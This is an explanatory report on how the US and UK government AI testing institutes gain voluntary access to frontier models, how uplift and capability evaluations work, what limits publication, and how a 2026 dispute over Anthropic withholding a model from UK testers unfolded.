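# How voluntary access and pre-publication review limit what US and UK government AI testers can find and publish

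## What do the US and UK institutes test, and what would show uplift?

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence are government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, particularly whether a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. They do much of this work before a model goes on sale, using copies that the companies building the models (the developers) lend them voluntarily. Neither body licenses models. Several parties, including the developer and the government itself, review a result before the public learns of it, and the published version may cover much less than the testers found.

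### The two institutes

The British government launched the UK institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to succeed a smaller body called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the institute was "not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, and that its tests would not aim to designate any system as safe. After about a year of testing, the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* still said that the science was too young for independent tests to work as certification. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI.

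The US institute also began as an AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department created under President Joe Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he criticized regulation but kept the testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

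After a White House lunch with technology executives in September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) covered the change with some scepticism. By 12 October the US institute had its third name, CAISSI. The mandate on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the 2025 mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI".

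The US institute's position within government is less stable than its mandate. It operates at the direction of the commerce secretary, though a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It has no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026, that his successor resigned after a few months, and that the head of NIST now fills in. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a similar account from The Information, which cited an unnamed White House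 official as saying that three senior staff would move to the White House. Neither account has been officially confirmed.

The two bodies differ most in money. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside "up to $10,000,000" for the US institute out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which House members sent to the appropriations committees in April 2026, also gives the allocation as $10 million. The UK institute received £240 million in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, a column in the Indian business daily Mint. The AP similarly puts the US budget at about one-eighth of the British one. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised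 the UK institute another £120 million in October 2026. That is more than ten years of the US allocation. The gap matters because the tests that bear most directly on misuse are also the slowest and most laborious to run.

### What uplift means

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task that comes from using an AI model instead of the tools otherwise available. Suppose that 10% of novices manage some laboratory task with a web browser, and that 15% of similar novices manage it with the model. (The numbers are invented.) The uplift is then

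15% − 10% = 5 percentage points,

or, as a ratio, 15 / 10 = 1.5. Both figures are correct and they can leave very different impressions. If the success rates were 0.1% and 0.15%, the ratio would still be 1.5, but the gain would be a twentieth of one percentage point. Among 1,000 people who tried, the first pair of rates means 50 extra successes and the second pair means half of one. A ratio without its baseline therefore cannot support any estimate of harm.

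Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. "The tools otherwise available" include older AI models, some of which anyone can download, as well as search engines. If a free model already brings the novices in the example to 14%, a new model that brings them to 15% gives an uplift of 5 points over web search but only 1 point over the free model. The 5-point figure suits someone asking how much AI in general has raised the danger, while a developer deciding whether to release this particular model may reasonably care more about the 1-point figure. A published figure is therefore hard to use unless the testers state the baseline.

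Uplift also depends on the user and the task. A trained virologist and a first-year student start from different baselines and get stuck at different steps, so the same model can raise their chances of success by different amounts.

### Four kinds of evidence

The UK institute has described four testing methods. They differ in cost, and even more in how directly their results support a claim about uplift.

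Question sets are the furthest from showing uplift. Testers give the model written questions, for instance on how to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and a second language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. The method is quick and covers many topics, but no human user takes part. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, because the tests do not mirror how people use a model, the grading can go wrong, and better elicitation might raise the score. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

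In agent tasks, testers connect the model to software tools and set it a problem with many steps. A common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. How much success at such a task shows about uplift depends on the domain. In cyber it can show a lot, because if the model can carry out an intrusion by itself, a novice who can start the program has gained most of that ability, provided the real target resembles the practice one. In biology, an agent's success at a computer covers only part of the job, because somebody still has to handle the materials.

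In expert red teaming, specialists spend time with the model, either working through the fixed steps of a scenario or pursuing a broad goal to see how far they get with the model's help. An expert can notice that an answer would have rescued a failing experiment, or that it sounds right but is useless, which a grading rubric may miss. This method does not measure uplift, because experts know what to ask and so may extract more than a novice would, and because there is usually no comparable group working without the model. The UK institute adds that its testers usually run each scenario only once. The result is an informed judgement that the model would help, without an estimate of how much.

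Only an uplift study directly measures how much a model helps people complete a task. Researchers give one group the model and another group the existing tools, set both the same task and compare the success rates. Because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, they have to use a harmless substitute task and must then argue that success at it predicts success at building a weapon. Volunteers may also be less patient than someone who means harm.

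These studies also need many participants. With 100 people in each group and the invented rates of 10% and 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −4 to +14 points, so the study could not rule out that the model made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size at the usual significance level, the researchers would need nearly 700 people per group. Smaller studies can still detect large effects, but a small study that finds "no significant uplift" may be compatible with a gain that a government would want to know about.

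Uplift studies provide the most direct evidence, but they are also the rarest. Under the tiered plan that the UK institute described, quick automated tests come first, and only worrying or surprising results trigger slower work. Testing in the top tier "can include" uplift studies. If the automated tests used a question set that missed a real danger, the study that might have caught it would not be run. The institute lists this problem among its open questions.

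### Why a capability score is not an uplift estimate

Question sets and agent tasks are capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. Uplift is the difference between people's success rates with and without the model, and a capability score doesn't estimate either rate.

Two hypothetical models could each answer 80% of a set of laboratory questions correctly but provide different uplift. Novices using model A ask vague questions, cannot tell which fifth of the answers is wrong, and succeed 10% of the time, the same rate as with web search, so the uplift is zero. Model B prompts users for what they have already tried and catches mistakes, and its users succeed 15% of the time, an uplift of 5 percentage points. A high score can also reflect knowledge that users could have found with any search engine.

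Low scores can also mislead, because the UK institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of cyber work to another. Weakness in one area therefore does not show that a model gives little help elsewhere. The same caution applies more strongly between domains. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes' joint assessment of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covers only cyber capabilities, and cyber results, good or bad, are little evidence of what a model can do in biology.

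Capability scores are still useful. If a model cannot improve on a search engine at any step of a task, even after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, large uplift on that task is unlikely. The AI Security Institute also hopes to use human studies to learn what level of capability goes with real gains, and then use inexpensive tests to identify later models that reach it. Testers could then roughly estimate uplift from a score, for tasks and users resembling those in the original study, whereas without such a study they would be guessing.

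The model being tested may also differ from the one the public gets. Commercial models come with safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting harmful help. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) states that developers frequently give the US institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the institute has completed more than 40 evaluations. This practice is useful because a refused question earns no marks, and testers cannot tell from refusals alone whether the model could have answered.

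But tests of the stripped model measure what it could do for someone who had bypassed its protections or stolen it. They don't measure the product's effect on an ordinary customer. In the running example, novices might reach 15% with the stripped model and only 11% with the product, because the product refuses most of their requests. An uplift of 5 points and an uplift of 1 point would then both be correct figures for what the press would call the same model. How long the product's figure stays at 11% depends on how well the safeguards hold up, which the UK institute tests separately.

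If a well-run uplift study finds no gain from a model with its safeguards removed, the product probably gives no uplift either, since safeguards are unlikely to make a model more useful to an attacker. If the study does find a gain, it doesn't show whether the product's safeguards would prevent it. Finding no gain from the product alone provides little evidence about what the model could do without its safeguards.

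### From access to publication

Five stages separate a model's abilities from what the public can read about them, and a finding can be weakened or lost at any stage.

1. Access. The developer decides whether to lend a model, when, and in what form, on terms that are largely voluntary. If the institute never receives the model, or receives a version unlike the one that matters, the finding never comes into existence.

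2. Testing. The institute's staff choose which risks to examine and how hard to push in the limited period before release. A real capability can escape them because they ran out of time, lacked the right tools or did not look in that domain.

3. Developer review. The developer may see draft results before anyone outside does, with rights that could run from correcting facts to approving the text. Details, comparisons or an entire unwelcome result can drop out here.

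4. Government clearance. The government makes its own decision on whether a finding may appear, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US institute had stopped releasing reports on certain systems, according to ABC News. A result can disappear at this point because it would instruct an attacker, because it draws on classified knowledge, or because officials find it inconvenient.

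5. Publication. The institute, or the developer in its own documents, puts out some account of the work. The baseline, the type of user, the state of the safeguards or the size of the sample can go missing in the summary, and without them a reader cannot work back to uplift even from a finding that survived everything else.

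## What must a developer do under the agreements, and does any law require more?

The US institute has announced testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No US law required these developers to sign. NIST, the institute's parent agency, described the agreements in two press releases without attaching the texts, so outsiders know what the developers promised only from a few paragraphs in those releases.

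### The US agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding, which state in writing how two parties intend to cooperate and which courts usually can't enforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

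Sixteen companies had already signed general safety commitments with the Biden administration. The new agreements went further because they let the government review the models themselves, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* pointed out.

In the announcement, NIST did not define "major" or say how many days before release a company had to provide a model, whether the safeguards would be on, what the institute could publish, or what would happen if a company sent nothing. The memoranda may settle all of this, but readers of the announcement alone can't tell whether a developer that hands over a model two days before launch has kept its promise.

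The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. They too cover evaluation before release and assessment afterwards, along with what NIST called "targeted research". NIST also said, as it had not in 2024, that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part. A developer that gives the institute access to a model may therefore be giving other agencies access too. The outside evaluators' regular channel for feedback is the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group.

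NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards, which implies that the institute sometimes has to work without such models. The statement describes what companies have done and doesn't establish that the institute can demand these versions. The announcement has the same gaps as the 2024 one on timing, publication and the consequences of a refusal.

NIST added that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The trade outlet MeriTalk identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST did not name any terms that had changed. The scope may have changed, since the 2024 announcement described research "across a range of risk areas" while the secretary's later directives concentrate on national security, but this is a guess. The 2024 announcement is therefore no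 longer a reliable guide to what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to do. The episode also shows how easily a new administration can rewrite such an agreement without telling the public what is different.

The legal form of the 2026 agreements is uncertain. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda but the 2026 ones "agreements", which could mean another non-binding memorandum or a research contract with some enforceable clauses. A contract might bind the government to protect a company's secrets while leaving the company free to decide which models to send. No full text of any of the five agreements appears to be public. The best-known freedom-of-information suit in this area concerns a separate White House framework, and the plaintiff's narrowed request does not include the institute's agreements, so even a complete victory would probably leave them unpublished.

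### The UK arrangements

The UK institute also depends on developers' consent. Its access to unreleased models grew out of the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where several governments and leading developers endorsed government testing before and after release. Their statement was non-binding, and it did not set a notice period or require any company to provide a particular model.

In 2025 the government published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and with OpenAI. These deal mostly with the use of AI in public services and the economy, and mention cooperation with the institute only in general terms. They do not specify how long the testers get, in what form they receive the model or who owns the results. If the institute has signed detailed access terms with developers, those terms do not appear to be public.

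The two institutes also have a memorandum with each other on joint research and a common approach to testing. It can help them compare methods, but because it is between two governments, it can't oblige a company to send its model to both.

### The order of 2 June 2026

For almost two years, the US government got access to unreleased models mainly through the institute's agreements. President Trump added another route with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

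The president nearly signed an earlier version of the order but postponed it on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews before dropping the idea. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows up to 30.

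The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, lend it a covered model, and help it choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

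The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply with the order. The period runs up to the release to trusted partners, although news reports tend to describe it as the month before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could receive it on 1 September or on 29 September. In either case, the government would have seen it more than a month before the public did. If the developer releases the model directly to the public, without giving it to trusted partners first, the order's wording does not make clear when the period ends.

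The designation does not cover chemical or biological misuse. A model that could greatly help a novice in a laboratory but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify, at least on the text of the order. The order also does not name the US institute. It gives the commerce secretary a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the institute to play a meaningful part because of its technical expertise. But the institute's own agreements still govern biological and chemical testing before release.

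Section 3(c) bars reading the framework provisions as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An agency therefore cannot rely on those provisions to block a launch, but the government keeps its powers under other laws, and the section does not bind Congress. Under a further clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company that thought the government had kept its model too long would need another legal basis to complain, perhaps a contract.

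### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the framework was complete by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then cited three unnamed sources who said the administration would give the details only to participating companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

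The framework's contents are known only from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download. "National security risks" sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold and might include biological risks. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the agencies broadened the criteria or the sources described them imprecisely.

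A month later, sources still could not say how a company should approach the government or who would review its model, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". Large developers in regular contact with officials can manage with a definition this vague, but a smaller company that was not invited to the briefing has no obvious way to find out whether its next model is covered.

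Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. It also sought the names of the participants and the legal basis for the process (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The first response, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long and nearly all redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in it beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

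The next response was more informative, although the government released nothing. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, and supplied an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a post on a small site that tracks AI incidents and lawsuits, summarised the index:

- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
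- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, which the government offered as its record on legal authority;
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* independently reported the refusal, which came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. By early November the framework was still secret, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

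The messages to companies listed in the index begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and run to 17 September. So the government was already clearing partners for early access while it was still writing the rules. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), published in The Next Web, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, which protects only properly classified material. Officials may have classified the framework after the August report, part of it may always have been classified, or the report may have been wrong. The government also claimed other exemptions, including one for internal deliberations, and could win on those alone.

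The framework is in use, though its contents are not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor a company has to release the results of a review, or even confirm that it took place. The public knows about the review of OpenAI's Astra model because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say in September that OpenAI had submitted it. He called the process "productive".

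### Where the law compels access

The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which gives the European Commission powers over companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those powers with fines. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

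A developer that refuses a valid request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. No publicly known provision in the US or UK arrangements carries a comparable penalty.

The European power also has limits. The Act generally does not cover testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so the Commission can require access but may get it only after release. The US and UK institutes often get access earlier, but only if the developer agrees. The delay matters a lot for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Article 92 also does not require anyone to publish an evaluation, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that supply the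 most powerful models must also test them and report serious incidents, but those reports go to regulators. The public might therefore learn no more from a compulsory European evaluation than from a voluntary American one.

| Arrangement | Who gets the model? | Can the developer refuse? | Must anyone publish the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institute's agreements | The institute, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | Apparently yes | No known duty |
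| UK institute's arrangements | The institute | Yes | No known duty |
| US order of June 2026 | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or experts it appoints | Not without risking a fine | No |

Illinois will require developers to undergo audits from 2028. An auditor normally checks whether a company is following the rules and procedures that apply to it. An audit might reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but it doesn't give a government institute access to the model, and the audit report need not include any measurement of what the model can do. The British government has not introduced a bill that would give the UK institute a right of access.

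A bill from US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. When Trump signed the June order, Hawley welcomed it and said he would make that sort of monitoring compulsory. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, also called on Congress to make review mandatory. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), another proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, combines transparency duties with independent audits and security testing. If Congress passed a law on access alone, developers could no longer keep a model from the testers, but the testers' findings could remain as obscure as they are now, so the law would also need a clause on publication.

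The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord that commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the controls are to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

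In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors. CNA's list of companies does not include Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US institute. The accord, as described in the published summaries, gives neither institute additional access.

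### The case for voluntary access, and against it

The easiest advantage of voluntary agreements to demonstrate is speed. The Biden administration created the US institute after an executive order in late 2023, and by August 2024 it had agreements with two of the leading developers. Hawley introduced his mandatory bill in September 2025 and was still asking Congress to enact it nine months later. Statutes are also slow to amend, while NIST could renegotiate its agreements when priorities changed, and it drafted the 2026 ones to be flexible as the technology changed. That flexibility also let the terms change out of public view.

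Supporters also argue that voluntary access makes companies more candid. A company that lends out a model with its safeguards removed is showing testers its product at its most dangerous. It may do this more readily for a technical partner than for a regulator that could use the results to fine it, and a company compelled to give access might have its lawyers work out the least it must supply. There is some evidence for this. Developers have sent models without safeguards, and have also let the US institute evaluate state-of-the-art systems that they had not released by May 2026. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* quotes a 2024 statement in which Altman welcomed the arrangement, and OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

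This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from NIST and from companies that benefit from seeming cooperative, and because outsiders can't see which models or versions the developers withheld. There is also no good comparison with compulsory testing yet, since the Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

The American process may not be very voluntary. De Mooy argues that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. She notes that while officials were writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine raised a milder concern, that the government might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Another firm, Taft, suggested in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking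 Government Review of AI Models* that participation could become an industry norm and that the classified benchmarks could later shape government purchasing rules.

If these critics are right, the candour argument is weaker too. A company that cooperates because it fears an export ban has the same reasons to be guarded as a company facing a fine, but it lacks the protections a statute would normally provide, such as a published threshold, a deadline and a way to appeal. Allen also says that the executive branch is choosing which products may be released, without legislation or any legal authority. That overstates what is known. The government needs little authority to make a request that a company can decline, so Allen's objection depends on whether companies can decline this one. Because the framework is secret, neither Allen nor the White House can settle this in public.

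The White House has defended the secrecy by saying that national security tests may contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that a spokesperson also said the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. Protecting classified information is a good reason to hide test questions, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them, but a poor reason to hide the notice period, the list of eligible companies or the rule on publishing results.

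De Mooy proposes a division along these lines, modelled on export controls. For decades the US government published the technical limits above which an encryption product or a computer needed a licence, but kept its own assessment methods secret. Under her proposal, the government would publish a similar trigger for AI review, based on computing power or on specified cyber capabilities. A capability trigger would be harder to apply than a limit on encryption key length, because there is no agreed measure of how good a model is at hacking. A computing threshold would be easy to apply but would miss an unusually capable small model. Developers would still know from it when to contact the government, which even some people briefed on the present framework could not say.

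## What happens when a model is withheld from the testers?

Anthropic released its Claude Mythos 5.1 model on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic broke no known rule, since the institute depends on developers' consent. The case is better documented than other failures of access, but Anthropic's reason for withholding the model is still not public.

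### How much access the UK had before

Until then Anthropic had given the institute unusually good access. The institute was the only government organisation outside the US to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing when the company announced it in the spring. It published findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fable is the version of Mythos that Anthropic sells to ordinary customers.

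The same month, the US government barred foreigners from using both models, including foreign employees of American AI companies. Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The controls ended after Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the US government more early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials took the episode as a warning. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean, according to a Russian-language account of the coverage, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A committee of MPs also concluded that the American restrictions showed that even allies could cut the UK off from critical technologies, according to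 MLex.

Yet the institute did test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected US organisations after a government review. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed to this and asked why Mythos 5.1 was different. Limiting a model to American customers does not by itself explain why British government testers could not have access to it.

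### September and October 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences and cybersecurity. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not emphasise what this meant for the UK institute. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the British testers had not received the model, although similar American organisations had. An unnamed British government source told the newspaper that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend.

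In its public replies on 9 September, the government avoided the point. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. When the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked about the report in the Commons, Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered that AI posed risks to national security and could also help reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all’*.

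The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, gave Parliament a clearer answer in September. He wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that no organisations outside the US had Mythos 5.1, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. According to The Indian Express, de Zoete was passing on what Anthropic had told the institute. His statement matches the company's announcement.

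De Zoete also offered some reassurance, writing that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps" (quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That would still be true if the institute missed several important releases in a year, provided it had tested some other model of about the same ability.

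On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, both unnamed. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the president. The official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story that Business Standard carried. These accounts from three unnamed people, including one official from each government, are fairly good evidence that someone made the request. The White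 House did not confirm it, and neither company would discuss it.

Some coverage went further, with Kelly writing that the institute would not get to test the models that the two companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But Politico had reported only a request for delay, and neither company has said what it did with these three models. A delay can still do as much damage as a refusal, because the UK institute gets no time to test a model before release if the American review lasts until launch day.

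The request may not have lasted long. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the UK before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed on the record the next day that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Argon is a Google model, but the reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The government did not list the other models. When reporters asked about access, Narayan said he was "very confident" that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models", according to The Indian Express, and added that a country relying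 on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". His statement shows that the institute had at least one very new model in October, but not that Anthropic had resumed sending its models.

It also does not show that the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. On 30 November, Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Burnham had spoken to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and asked AI companies to work with the institute. By then, neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have said publicly whether the British testers had examined the model after its release.

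### Did Anthropic act at Washington's request?

Anthropic probably withheld the model at the US government's request, but nobody has said so on the record. Politico wrote only that Anthropic "appears" to have gone along with the White House. According to Minval Politika, some Whitehall officials had suspected an American request before Politico's story but had no confirmation. Anthropic declined to comment both times.

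The circumstantial evidence is reasonably strong. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government on who would get the model. A ban had just kept its best products off the market for weeks, and it had promised the government more early access as part of getting the ban lifted. The unnamed official also described a policy covering every new frontier model, which would include Mythos 5.1 if the description was accurate.

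GPT-6 Astra is hard to square with this explanation. The UK institute tested it before release at almost exactly the time when Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1. If the White House had the same policy for both companies, Astra should have been withheld too. The policy may have concerned the order of testing. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the US government's own review, and the US review may have finished before the UK institute began. Alternatively, officials may have made the request only after Astra had gone to the UK, or made it to Anthropic first. No public source gives the date of the request, so it's hard to choose between these possibilities.

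Anthropic could also have decided on its own to withhold the model. It had recently lost three weeks of sales to an export ban, so it could have seen the risk of sending its most sensitive model abroad without being told. In that case, the British would have lost access because of American policy even though no American official had asked for it. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, describes the companies as having to choose between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House. The UK has no similar threat to make against them.

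### Late access and halted tests

An earlier dispute was over whether the UK institute received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its launch in March 2025 or only afterwards. Critics invoked the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in AI development, says it coordinated a cross-party letter about the commitments that more than 60 British politicians signed. The commitments set no deadline for giving a model to a government, so critics could more easily accuse Google of ignoring the spirit of the commitments than prove a breach.

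Late access is less serious than no access, but it means testers can't influence the product before launch. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development and that it had changed its defences because of what they found. Testers who get a model after launch can still find the same weaknesses, but by then customers, and perhaps attackers, are already using it.

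Google seems to have given testers its next major model, Gemini 3, before deployment. In a written question in January 2026, an MP assumed that it had, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

This reticence goes back to the institute's first months. Press reports in early 2024 described its access to unreleased models as patchy, and outsiders could not check those reports because the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By autumn 2026 the government was willing to name Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both good news for the institute. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access.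 Readers who count only the models officials mention will therefore tend to overestimate how reliably the institute gets access, though an unmentioned model may still have been tested.

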